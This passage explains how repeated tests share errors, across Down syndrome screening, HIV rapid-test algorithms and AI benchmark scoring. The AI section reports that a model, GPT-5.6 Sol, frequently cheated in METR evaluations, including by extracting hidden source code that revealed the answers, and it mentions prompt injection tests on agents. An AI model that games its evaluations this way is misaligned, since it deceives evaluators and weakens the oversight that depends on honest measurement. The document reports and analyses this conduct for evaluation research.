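The second test therefore flagged about 370 women with unaffected pregnancies whom the first test had cleared at the same cut-off. It flagged a much higher proportion of those with a positive first result, partly because both calculations include age and partly because the markers are correlated.

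Platt and colleagues concluded that offering both tests would detect 98% of affected pregnancies but put 17% of patients in the "at risk" group. Unlike the 8.9% and 38.7%, the 17% is a share of all patients. It is roughly the 9.4% flagged by the first test plus 8.9% of the remaining 90.6%, or 17.5%. The 38.7% does not add to this total, because those women are already counted in the 9.4%. The 98% is partly a projection, because the first test detected 52 of 61 affected pregnancies and two of the nine women it missed never had the second test. The second test detected six of the other seven. At that rate across all nine, the two tests together would detect just under 60 of the 61. With only seven affected pregnancies to go on, the second test's detection rate among women who were negative on the first could be anywhere from 42% to nearly 100%.

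The usual figures for second-trimester screening at the time were 65% detection and 5% false positives. From these, a planner could have predicted that adding such a test to the first would give 95% detection and flag about 14% of women. Both observed rates were higher, probably because many women in the trial were older. About 1 in 140 had an affected pregnancy, far above the rate for a 30-year-old. Among women aged 35 or over, the first test alone flagged 15.2% of unaffected pregnancies. The same pair of tests would raise fewer false alarms in a younger population, so the 17% reflects the women's ages as well as the effect of ignoring the first result.

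The observed detection rate may also be too high because of what Cuckle describes as a "non-viability" bias in trials of this kind. Some affected pregnancies would miscarry naturally. If screening detects one of these and the woman has a diagnosis, researchers count it as a success. If screening misses it and it miscarries, they may never learn that it was affected. Suppose a test detects 80 of 100 affected pregnancies, and five of the 20 it misses miscarry without a diagnosis. Researchers would count 80 detections out of 95, or 84%. For this reason Cuckle considers detection rates from statistical models more reliable than those observed in large trials where doctors acted on the results.

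### Three ways to use both results

In *Screening for fetal chromosomal abnormalities* (2007), the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (ACOG) advised against second-trimester screening after a first-trimester screen, unless it was part of a scheme that combined the two. It based this advice mainly on expert opinion. It accepted three schemes:

- *Integrated screening* produces one risk from nuchal translucency, PAPP-A and the quad test. The woman receives no result until the second stage is complete.
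- *Stepwise screening* gives her a first-trimester result. If her risk is very high, her doctor offers a diagnostic procedure immediately. Otherwise she can have the quad test, and the laboratory calculates a new risk from both sets of markers.
- *Contingent screening* also acts immediately on a very high risk, but offers the quad test only to women with an intermediate risk. Those with a low risk need no further screening.

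All three screening methods would correct the error in the first woman's case. Integrated and stepwise screening would give her a final risk of about 1 in 1,000. Contingent screening would usually stop after her first-trimester result of 1 in 3,000.

*Contingent screening for Down syndrome* (Cuckle, Malone and colleagues, 2008) compared the schemes using data from FASTER, a large trial in which women had markers measured in the first and second trimesters. It calculated retrospectively what each scheme would have found in 86 affected and 32,269 unaffected pregnancies. In its contingent scheme, a first-trimester risk above 1 in 30 was positive and one below 1 in 1,500 was negative. Women in between had their risk recalculated with the second-trimester markers, and the result was positive if the new risk was above 1 in 270.

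The two outer cut-offs make sense because more evidence is available later. The second test would have to lower a woman's odds more than ninefold to move her from a risk of 1 in 30 to below 1 in 270, or raise them more than fivefold to move her from 1 in 1,500 to above 1 in 270. Waiting is most useful for women between the outer cut-offs, since the second test could more easily change the decision.

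| Scheme | Affected pregnancies detected | Unaffected pregnancies flagged | Women needing second-trimester markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contingent | 91% (78 of 86) | 4.5% (about 1,450) | 23% |
| Stepwise | 92% (79 of 86) | 5.1% (about 1,650) | nearly all |
| Integrated | 88% (76 of 86) | 4.9% (about 1,580) | all |

The number of affected pregnancies detected differs by at most three between schemes, which is too few to rank them by detection. The difference in workload is much clearer. Contingent screening would have asked about 7,400 women to return, compared with almost 32,000 under stepwise screening, and would have missed one more affected pregnancy.

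Cuckle and colleagues concluded that the comparison agreed with earlier models, but the predicted false-positive rate varies between models. Cuckle's 2014 model predicts that contingent screening detects 88% of affected pregnancies with a false-positive rate of only 1.6%. Its cut-off is a 1 in 250 risk at birth, which is harder to exceed than the trial's cut-off of a 1 in 270 risk in mid-pregnancy. In the trial, 1 in 376 women had an affected pregnancy, so they were probably also older than the women in the model.

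*Sequential combined test, second trimester maternal serum markers, and circulating fetal cells* describes a later programme that tried contingent screening in practice. The programme enrolled 24,408 pregnancies and detected 60 of 62 cases of Down syndrome (97%), with 2.8% false positives. The two missed cases were found at birth. The detection rate is not corrected for miscarriages, so it may be too high, for the reason Cuckle gives. The false-positive rate is better evidence because it is based on thousands of pregnancies.

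### Early results or fewer false alarms

A lower false-positive rate means fewer diagnostic procedures and fewer losses of unaffected pregnancies. The simplest way to achieve it is to wait for all the test results, as integrated screening does. But Graham (2007), in *ACOG Releases Guidelines on Screening for Fetal Chromosomal Abnormalities*, notes that the three-to-four-week wait may increase anxiety. A woman at high risk also loses the option of chorionic villus sampling, and one who doesn't return for the second stage gets no result.

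Some people consider it unethical to withhold a worrying result. Hobbins (2005), in *Non-Invasive Prenatal Diagnosis Screening*, recalls that this objection was raised against FASTER, although its doctors told women immediately if the scan showed a very large nuchal translucency. An early result gives a woman more time to decide what to do, allows a safer procedure if she chooses to end the pregnancy, and reassures her sooner if her risk is low.

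The UK National Screening Committee chose not to recommend integrated screening, partly because of cost. According to *Non-Invasive Screening Tools for Down's Syndrome*, its other main reason was that a woman at high risk after the first stage might not return and might never receive proper counselling. In the contingent programme, where women knew that their first result was intermediate, 98% had the second test.

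Contingent and stepwise screening give up some early detection to reduce false positives. In the FASTER data, the first-stage cut-off of 1 in 30 detected 60% of affected pregnancies and flagged 1.2% of unaffected ones. The earlier trial's cut-off of 1 in 270 detected 85% in the first trimester but flagged 9.4%. The trials also differed in other ways, including the women's ages, but a stricter first-stage cut-off leaves more affected pregnancies for the second stage to find.

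Cell-free DNA testing, which analyses fragments of placental DNA in the mother's blood, has since eased this trade-off. LeFevre and Sundermeyer report a 99.7% detection rate and a 0.04% false-positive rate from about ten weeks of pregnancy. Doctors use the test either as the first screen or to follow up a positive result from an older test.

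## HIV diagnosis: successive tests that share errors

Prenatal laboratories could correct their main mistake by taking the first result into account in the next test. HIV clinics usually do this already, since they give the second test only to people who react to the first. The clinics' predictions went wrong instead because infection became rarer among the people tested and because different tests gave false positives on the same blood.

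Clinics in Africa mostly use rapid tests for HIV, which show a coloured line when a blood sample contains antibodies that bind to HIV proteins. A test is called *reactive* if the line appears. A person wrongly diagnosed with HIV may take antiretroviral drugs for life without needing them.

### The testing sequence

The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends three different tests in a fixed order. WHO's *Consolidated guidelines on differentiated HIV testing services* (2024) set out these steps:

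- If the first test is non-reactive, the person is HIV-negative and testing stops.
- If the first test is reactive, staff run the second, and if that is reactive too, they run the third.
- If all three are reactive, the person is HIV-positive.
- If the first two are reactive and the third is not, the result is inconclusive and the person returns after 14 days.
- If the second test is non-reactive, staff repeat the first. A non-reactive repeat means the person is HIV-negative, and a reactive one means the result is inconclusive.

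WHO's *Consolidated guidelines on HIV testing services, 2019* (2020) sets a target that at least 99% of positive diagnoses be correct. Each test needs a sensitivity of at least 99% and a specificity of at least 98%, although the product table in the 2024 guidelines requires 99% specificity for the second and third tests. The most sensitive test goes first because no later test can find an infection that it misses.

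A positive HIV diagnosis requires a positive result on every test, so the tests' false-positive rates multiply if their errors are independent.

### What the specifications predict

Suppose 100,000 people come for testing, 5% of them are infected, and each test has 99% sensitivity and 98% specificity. The first test is positive for 4,950 of the 5,000 infected people and 1,900 of the 95,000 uninfected people. If the second test's errors are independent of the first's, it is also positive for about 4,900 of those 4,950 infected people and 38 of those 1,900 uninfected people. About 99.2% of the positive diagnoses are then correct, just above WHO's target.

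If only 1% are infected, the same two tests give about 980 true diagnoses and 40 false ones, so 96.1% are correct. The number of false diagnoses has hardly changed, but there are only a fifth as many true ones. Even if the second test has 99% specificity, only 98.0% of diagnoses are correct.

If the second test repeats 20% of the first test's false positives, then when 5% of the people tested are infected, 380 uninfected people receive a positive diagnosis instead of 38, and the share of positive diagnoses that are correct falls to 92.8%.

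| Tests required for a diagnosis | Correct if 5% are infected | Correct if 1% are infected |
|---|---|---|
| Two, with independent errors | 99.2% | 96.1% |
| Two, the second repeating 20% of false positives | 92.8% | 71.2% |
| Three, all with independent errors | over 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Three, the second repeating 20% and the third independent | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| Three, the second and third each repeating 20% | 98.5% | 92.5% |

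A third test can therefore make up for a poor second one, but only if its errors differ from those of the earlier tests. When 1% of the people tested are infected, an independent third test raises the share of people positive on every test who are infected from 71.2% to 99.2%, while one that repeats 20% of the remaining false positives raises it to only about 92.5%.

### False diagnoses in the field

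In late 2004, the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) noticed that some patients in its HIV programme in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, still had high counts of the immune cells that HIV destroys. They had been diagnosed after two positive rapid tests, but they tested negative when staff retested them. MSF reviewed its procedures and supervised its counsellors more closely, but the false diagnoses continued.

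*The Evaluation of a Rapid In Situ HIV Confirmation Test* (Klarkowski, Wazome and colleagues, 2009) covers 2,864 clients tested between January and May 2006. Counsellors gave each client two rapid tests, Determine and Uni-Gold, at the same time. Both tests were reactive for 365 clients. A reference laboratory in Rwanda then examined 229 of those clients' samples by western blot, which shows antibodies to each HIV protein separately, and could not confirm HIV infection in 24 of them (10.5%, 95% confidence interval 6.6% to 15.2%).

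About 11.4% of the clients were infected. At that base rate, two independent tests that met WHO's minimum would produce, on average, fewer than one false diagnosis among 229 double positives. If the other double positives resembled the 229, about 1.5% of uninfected clients reacted falsely to both tests, compared with 0.04% for independent tests and 0.4% for tests with a 20% overlap. Either the overlap must have been much larger than 20%, or the individual tests must have been much less specific than 98%. The number of double positives doesn't show which.

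Klarkowski and colleagues calculated that only 77.8% of positive diagnoses from the same two tests would be correct if 5% of clients were infected, and 57.6% if 2% were. Some of the 24 clients may have caught HIV too recently for a western blot to confirm it, and MSF could not follow them up. But 12 of the 24 samples reacted only to gp41, a protein in the virus's outer envelope, which the researchers argue does not fit early infection.

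MSF also audited its HIV clinics. Shanks, Klarkowski and O'Brien (2013), in *False Positive HIV Diagnoses in Resource Limited Settings*, report 44 patients with false diagnoses in the Democratic Republic of Congo, seven in Ethiopia and two in Burundi. Some of these patients' partners had abandoned them.

The rate of false positive diagnoses seems to have been far lower in Chókwè, Mozambique. According to *Low and Decreasing Prevalence and Rate of False Positive HIV Diagnosis*, surveyors retested 5,568 people there who had been diagnosed earlier, and 34 did not test positive again. Further testing of 33 of them confirmed 30 as negative, about 0.5% of everyone retested. That figure may be too low, because the surveyors used the country's standard rapid tests, and anyone whose blood still reacted falsely to those tests would have tested positive again.

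### Repeatable reactions and human mistakes

Two brands of test can share errors because they use the same viral protein to detect antibodies. Several rapid tests use gp41, so an antibody that binds to gp41 in an uninfected person can make all of them react. Manufacturers also relabel one another's products, and two brands may contain the same protein preparation.

Other infections can cause such reactions. WHO lists sleeping sickness, dengue and visceral leishmaniasis. Participants in vaccine trials may also have antibodies that react with HIV tests. Klarkowski and colleagues suggest that people displaced by the conflict around Bukavu had less immunity to local diseases and so produced more of these non-specific antibodies, but their study could not test this.

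Staff can also swap samples, copy a result wrongly or misread a line. Repeating the test on the same sample helps to distinguish these mistakes from biological reactions, because a swapped label is unlikely to recur, while an antibody that caused a reaction is still in the sample. *HIV misdiagnosis in sub-Saharan Africa* describes such a check at six testing sites in five countries. Among 2,786 clients, the sites gave 16 false-positive and eight false-negative results. When researchers repeated the sites' own tests on six of the false-negative samples, all six were positive, which suggests human error. When they repeated the tests on 13 of the false-positive samples, eight were positive again.

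In Bukavu, laboratory staff repeated the rapid tests on 330 double positives and agreed with the counsellors every time. The check is weaker because the staff knew the earlier results, but the reference laboratory's blinded results are also evidence against large-scale mix-ups.

Faint lines are harder to classify because they depend on both the antibody and the reader's judgement. In Bukavu, 17 of the 229 samples gave a faint line on at least one test, and western blot confirmed none of them. It also failed to confirm seven (3.3%) of the 212 samples with two strong lines. Treating faint lines as inconclusive would have prevented most of the false diagnoses but would still have missed the 99% target.

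WHO recommends that clinics repeat the whole sequence before a patient starts treatment, ideally at another site and with another batch of tests. This can catch a clerical mistake or a bad batch. It helps much less when a patient has an antibody that reacts with all the products, so WHO does not count it towards the 99% target.

### Why WHO moved to three reactive tests

WHO used to set the number of tests by national prevalence. Countries where at least 5% of people had HIV could make a diagnosis after two reactive tests, and other countries needed three. But prevalence includes people who already know they are infected and don't need a test. As treatment keeps more of them alive, prevalence can stay high while infection becomes rare among the people who come for testing.

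WHO (2019) projected that 8.4% of adults in Malawi would have HIV in 2025, but that only 1.5% of tests would be positive. The old rule would have allowed Malawi to use two tests because it was based on the prevalence among all adults instead of the share of tests that were positive. Even 1.5% was too high for new diagnoses, because almost half of the people counted as newly positive already knew they had HIV. Without them, the projection was 0.5%.

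WHO therefore encouraged countries in November 2019 to require three reactive tests once fewer than 5% of those tested were positive. WHO's *Preventing HIV misdiagnosis* (2023) describes this guidance more firmly, as a recommendation to all countries regardless of prevalence.

The main evidence was a model that compared the two strategies per 100,000 people:

| | Two tests, 5% infected | Three tests, 5% infected | Two tests, 1% infected | Three tests, 1% infected |
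|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive diagnoses | 45 | 1 | 47 | 1 |
| False-negative results | 50 | 60 | 10 | 12 |
| Correct positive diagnoses | 99.1% | over 99.9% | 95.4% | 99.9% |
| Cost | $373,956 | $385,482 | $365,198 | $366,830 |

The two-test figures are slightly worse than those in the earlier calculation because the old strategy used a third test when the first two repeatedly disagreed, and that test could lead to a positive diagnosis.

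The third test also delays or misses some correct diagnoses. When 5% are infected, it prevents about 44 false diagnoses, but about 50 fewer infected people receive a positive result at first. Most of these 50 get an inconclusive result and must return two weeks later, and about ten get a negative result. When 1% are infected, it prevents 46 false diagnoses, and only about ten fewer infected people receive a positive result. The case for a third test is therefore much stronger when infection is rare.

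Cost is a weak objection to a third test. At a webinar held by CQUIN (2024), a network run from Columbia University, a participant worried that some patients would now need six test kits, presumably three for the diagnosis and three for the repeat before treatment. The reply was that the first test accounts for most of the cost, because everyone takes it and few go on to the third. In WHO's model, the third test adds about 3% to costs when 5% of people are infected and 0.4% when 1% are. At 1%, that is about $35 for each false diagnosis prevented, before counting any savings on treatment.

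The bigger weakness of WHO's model is that it assumes the tests' errors are independent. In a household survey in Nigeria, where 1.4% of people had HIV, only about 94% of two-test diagnoses were correct. Two independent tests at the minimum standard would have made about 97% of diagnoses correct, yet WHO treats the survey as confirmation of its modelling. False diagnoses were roughly twice as common as expected, so falling HIV prevalence explains only part of the problem.

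A third test can also increase false diagnoses if it serves as a tie-breaker. Under that rule, which WHO does not recommend, a person whose first test is reactive and second is not receives a positive diagnosis if the third reacts. Two false reactions out of three are then enough for a false diagnosis. If errors are independent, this roughly doubles the number of false diagnoses compared with requiring both of the first two tests to react, and when 1% of those tested are infected, only 92.7% of positive diagnoses are correct. In one Ugandan study that WHO cites, the tie-breaker accounted for 123 of 129 false positives. *Evaluation of HIV testing algorithms in Ethiopia* (Shanks, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2015) reports a comparison by MSF researchers of the rule with their own sequence, and its full title names the tie-breaker and faint test lines as contributors to false diagnoses.

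Malawi has since adopted three consecutive tests. According to WHO, an analysis led by the country's health ministry found that at least 371 people in selected facilities would otherwise have received a false diagnosis in 2023. WHO does not report how many people were tested or diagnosed in those facilities, so the figure cannot be compared with the predicted rate.

### Measuring the second test on the first test's errors

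WHO (2015) had already told countries to check that their chosen tests shared as few false reactions as possible. The direct way to check is to run the second test on samples that reacted falsely on the first and count how many react falsely again.

In *Designing HIV Testing Algorithms Based on 2015 WHO Guidelines*, Kosack, Shanks and colleagues (2017) ran eight rapid tests on samples from the six sites. Determine, the first test, gave false positives on 124 samples. The table shows how often each of the other seven tests also gave false positives on those 124 samples, and how often it did so across all 1,474 uninfected samples.

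| Second test | False reactions among all uninfected samples | False reactions among Determine's 124 false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Vikia | 4.1% | 37% |
| Insti | 10.2% | 23% |
| Genie Fast | 6.9% | 21% |
| First Response | 9.6% | 19% |
| Uni-Gold | 2.6% | 9% |
| SD Bioline | 2.9% | 7% |
| Stat-Pak | 0.7% | 5% |

The samples were not a cross-section of everyone tested, so the percentages are only a rough guide to ordinary use. Still, all seven tests erred more often on Determine's false positives than on uninfected samples in general. Vikia repeated far more of Determine's errors than Insti did, although the middle column alone makes Vikia look like the better second test. Running Vikia before Determine would not help, because the same 46 samples react to both tests in either order.

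WHO staff and the MSF researchers disagreed about what the poor results of individual tests meant. *Alert, but not alarmed* (Johnson, Sands and colleagues, 2017) accepted the findings from the six sites and saw them as support for validating the whole sequence of tests, but rejected the researchers' discussion of them. *Response to comment on "Alert, but not alarmed"* (Kosack, Page and colleagues, 2017) replied that poor individual tests will also affect the sequence.

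Kosack and colleagues' simulations support both points. At Baraka, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where 8% of clients tested positive, the share of correct two-test diagnoses depended heavily on which test followed Determine. It was 75.8% with Vikia, 89.2% with Uni-Gold, 94.3% with SD Bioline and 98.7% with Stat-Pak. Requiring Vikia as a third test after Determine and Stat-Pak left the share at 98.7%, while requiring SD Bioline instead raised it to 100%. The difference between 98.7% and 100% is only a few samples, but it shows how a third test can add nothing if it repeats the errors left after the first two.

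The tests must share very few false positives to meet WHO's target. With the minimum sensitivity and specificity, and 5% of those tested infected, the second test may repeat at most 2.6% of the first test's false positives. None of the seven tests paired with Determine met this limit. If 1% are infected, the limit for two tests falls to 0.5%. With three tests, the second and third may each repeat about 7% of the false positives that reach it.

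Showing that a pair meets the 2.6% limit takes a large study. By the rule of three, the second test would have to correctly return a negative result for all of about 115 false positives from the first test. A first test with 98% specificity produces that many in nearly 6,000 uninfected people. A country that tests 500 uninfected people can expect about ten false positives. That is enough to reveal the problem in a pair like Determine and Vikia, which would almost certainly share at least one of the ten, but far too few to show that a better pair meets the limit.

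## AI benchmarks: the same test run or scored in different ways

HIV programmes run several different tests on one person's blood, but in AI testing even a single test can give different results for the same model when different people run or score it. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Laboratories that share a benchmark and pass mark still each decide how to word the prompts, how much text the model may write, which tools it gets and how to extract an answer from its output.

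The cases here come from joint tests by government institutes, from the research group METR and from the ARC Prize foundation. None includes a count of failures after release, so they can show how far apart two measurements of one model may be, but not which better predicts what happens in use.

### Three institutes and one model

In October and November 2024, the AI safety institutes of the US, the UK and Singapore tested Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published the results as a pilot. The aim of the pilot was to learn how to test jointly, so it didn't matter that the benchmarks were already easy for good models.

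One of them, GSM8K, consists of school maths problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to write out its reasoning before answering, and the US and Singapore used the same eight examples. Yet the model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in the UK's and 96.4% in the US's.

The institutes shared their code and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to limits on output length and to how their programs extracted the final answer. A model that reaches the limit while still reasoning never gives an answer, and a program that searches the wrong part of the output can mark a correct answer wrong. After the corrections, Singapore's score was 96.2%. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the corrections added about 83 correct answers.

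SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension test, uses an F1 score that compares the model's answer with a reference answer. If P is the share of the model's words that are in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's words that are in the model's answer, then F1 = 2PR/(P + R). A model that puts a correct two-word answer into a four-word phrase has P = 0.5 and R = 1, and scores 0.67. Wordy answers lose points even when they are right, so instructions about the form of the answer can change the score.

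On this benchmark, the institutes deliberately varied their prompts. The UK gave basic instructions without examples and measured an F1 score of 73.3 out of 100. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The US asked the model to reason first, spent extra time on detailed instructions and got 82.7.

Suppose a buyer accepts the model only if it reaches a fixed pass mark:

| Benchmark and pass mark | Singapore | UK | US |
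|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 95%, before the corrections | fail (89.9) | fail (94.8) | pass (96.4) |
| GSM8K, 95%, after the corrections | pass (96.2) | fail (94.8) | pass (96.4) |
| SQuAD 2.0, 75 | pass (77.5) | fail (73.3) | pass (82.7) |
| SQuAD 2.0, 80 | fail (77.5) | fail (73.3) | pass (82.7) |

The UK's failure on GSM8K means little, because 94.8% is 0.2 points below the threshold, which is within the UK's stated margin of 0.6. The SQuAD results differ by far more than their margins.

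In tests for dangerous abilities, a high score is the bad result. Suppose the three SQuAD scores measured a hazardous skill, and a score of 80 or more required the developer to add safeguards. Only the US result would require them. If the model had to pass every test, the US result alone would rightly block its release. The two lower scores would not be reassuring, because the US got a higher score from the same model on the same benchmark.

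### What the later joint tests found

For its second exercise, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes agreed on prompts and software for the cybersecurity tests before testing began. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this made the review faster. In the multilingual tests, human reviewers still found errors in the automated grading, especially in languages such as Telugu and Farsi.

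The third exercise covered agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in nine languages covering fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Model graders disagreed with human graders on 15 to 41% of tasks. The overall pass rate was also hard to interpret, because a refusal counted as a pass on malicious tasks but as a failure on harmless ones.

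When an attacker had hidden instructions inside a harmless task, both agents passed more often in Farsi than in English. The Canadian testers suspect that the agents were worse at following the hidden instructions in Farsi. If so, the higher pass rate reflected less ability rather than more caution. The testers expect the agents to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves.

The cybersecurity part was closer to an experiment on the harness. Testers gave two models, E and F, 119 hacking puzzles with ten attempts at each, then changed one setting at a time. Most changes made little difference:

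- Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) solved almost no more puzzles. Model E had hit the lower limit in about 81% of its failures on the harder benchmark, but mostly because it was repeating itself.
- Without one of their two main tools, the agents usually found a way round, such as running Python through the command line. Success fell slightly, and they used many more tokens.
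- Different prompts lowered average success on the easier benchmark by up to six percentage points. Model E stayed ahead of Model F, and the researchers' statistical model found no significant effect.

Temperature was the exception. When it rose from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on the easier benchmark fell by 39%, while Model F's hardly changed. (The report's closing summary swaps the two models, but its detailed results point to E.) Seah and colleagues think this may be because Model F also had settings that restricted it to the more probable next words. The same temperature therefore allowed more randomness in Model E than in Model F, much as the same acceptable quality limit gave unequal protection to factory lots of different sizes.

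Some of the puzzles were faulty. One prompt gave the wrong name for a file the agent was meant to use, encrypt.txt instead of encrypt.py, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical problems in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. These figures don't show how many attempts would have succeeded without the problems, because the agents could still have solved those puzzles another way.

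### Three scores from the same runs

Testers can also agree on how to run a test and still get different scores from the same runs. This happened when METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI agents, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

METR expresses an agent's ability as a *50% time horizon*: the length of task that the agent is likely to complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that "length" means the time a human expert needs, and not the time the agent takes. METR has more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them, runs the agent six times on each, and fits a curve of this form:

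chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, β determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the value of t at which that chance is one half.

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's tests, at a higher detected rate than any other public model METR had tested with its ReAct harness (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR had to decide how to score the runs in which the model cheated.

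An invented example shows how much the scoring of cheating matters. Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of one-hour tasks. On 16-hour tasks, it succeeds honestly in 40% of runs, cheats in 20% and fails in 40%. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate on the long tasks is 40%, and the horizon, the task length at which the success curve crosses 50%, is 8.5 hours. If the tester discards the cheating runs, the rate is 50% (40 of the remaining 80 runs in every 100), and the horizon is 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 60%, and the horizon is 50 hours, about three times the length of the longest task in the example.

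METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol were even further apart:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. It regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and the two larger estimates are both above that limit. The interval around the 11.3-hour estimate also extends far beyond it.

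The rules measure different things. Counting cheating as failure measures the model's success by permitted means, but may understate its ability, since a model that cheated might also have been able to do the task properly. Counting it as success measures how well the model gets a high score by any means. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, and could also distort the result if the model cheats mainly on tasks it can't otherwise solve. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how much a model cheats.

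If a company had promised stronger safeguards at a horizon of 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below the threshold under the standard rule and above it under the other two rules. METR judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR reports that this review did not change its conclusions.

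The rule also affects comparisons with other models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that an estimate of 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. An estimate of 270 hours would put it far ahead.

Time horizons can change even without a dispute over cheating. When METR (2026) introduced new tasks and testing software in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR does not appear to have published a more reliable horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol since June. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* examined METR's data file on 6 October 2026 and found that the last update in the page's log was from 8 May.

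### One model, two harnesses

The gap between harnesses is easiest to see on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out the goal and rules by trial and error, and the score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports two sets of results for OpenAI's newest flagship model on the same games.

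The *Standard harness* is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes. The *Provider Adapter harness* uses features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next and uses *compaction*, which condenses a long conversation to save space.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
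|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra's best scores were 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter. Even with no reasoning effort, it scored higher on the Provider Adapter than it did with maximum effort on the Standard harness. The gap ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to 80 at low effort, so no fixed correction can convert one score into the other. Differences of a point or two within a column mean little, because ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run for each score.

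Two months earlier, OpenAI had criticised the official harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) for discarding GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropping the oldest messages when the history became too long. The model could see its recent moves and short notes about them, but not the plans behind them. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and used compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later showed a larger effect.

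ARC Prize still treats the Standard score as the one to compare across companies, because every company's model gets the same minimal interface. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with that interface. The Provider Adapter score measures how well a model performs with the memory features its developer built for it. ARC Prize's testing policy now lists both harnesses, requires separate labels for their results, and still refers readers to the September scores for Astra.

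Readers can easily overlook which harness produced a score. OpenAI's launch announcement cited the 99.9% as reaching the benchmark's ceiling. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that people compared that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness, and acknowledges that TNW's own coverage did the same. On the Standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement but leaves more than a third of the possible score unearned.

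A harness can also add abilities of its own. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a custom system called Tycho that scored 100% on the public games in July 2026, before Astra's release. Tycho can have a separate builder write a program that models the game, then use that program to plan. ARC Prize does not normally verify such entries, and anyone can study the public games in advance, so the result is weaker evidence than Astra's. If the score is correct, it measures the performance of the whole system, not of the model alone.

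### Faults and choices

Singapore's lost answers and the wrong file name were faults, as was a mistake in METR's curve fitting that affected its published horizons until METR corrected it in March 2026. Once testers find such a fault, they can agree on what should have happened, and correcting it usually brings their results closer together. Singapore and the US, for example, ended up only 0.2 points apart on GSM8K.

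Testers choose the SQuAD prompts, how to treat cheating and the ARC-AGI-3 harness. Those who choose differently measure different quantities, so they could share all their code and still get different scores. Averaging the scores doesn't help either, because the average of 62.7% and 99.9% is 81.3%, which is not Astra's score under any set-up.

Whether a test setting is a fault depends on what the test is for. A token limit that accidentally cuts off the model's answers is a fault, but if a buyer can afford only short answers, the same limit is a sensible part of the test and the lower score is the relevant one. OpenAI and ARC Prize have a similar disagreement about discarding the model's reasoning. OpenAI thinks this hides an ability that its products normally use, while ARC Prize wants to know what a model can do without that help.

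### Standard set-ups or best performance

A standard set-up makes it easier to attribute a difference in scores to the models. In the SQuAD results, the US institute's extra work on its prompts raised scores by as much as many improvements between models. A standard also stops a company from trying several harnesses and reporting only the most convenient result. For similar reasons, the institutes discussed registering their methods before a test and agreeing on how to report negative results.

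But an identical set-up can favour one model over another, as the temperature settings did. It may also understate what a model can do for its users, who will have the developer's features. In a test for dangerous abilities, this causes a false pass, since people who want to misuse a model have no reason to limit themselves to a neutral harness. After the third exercise, Seah and colleagues therefore recommended adjusting settings such as temperature for each model, and allowing enough tokens that more would make no difference.

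The case for drawing out a model's best performance is stronger when a release decision depends on a dangerous ability, because the developer needs to know what a determined user could achieve. If a school is buying a maths tutor, a score that depends on expert prompts may be too high, because its pupils won't write them. A standard set-up is usually better for ranking models, provided that nobody mistakes the score for the most a model can do.

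METR tries to combine the two approaches. It first chooses and adjusts a harness for each model on a small development set of tasks, then measures performance on a separate, larger set, so testers can't tune the harness to the tasks that are scored. But testers may still work harder on some models than on others, and a model that gets less attention may seem less capable than it is.

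## AI red teaming: what counts as a successful attack

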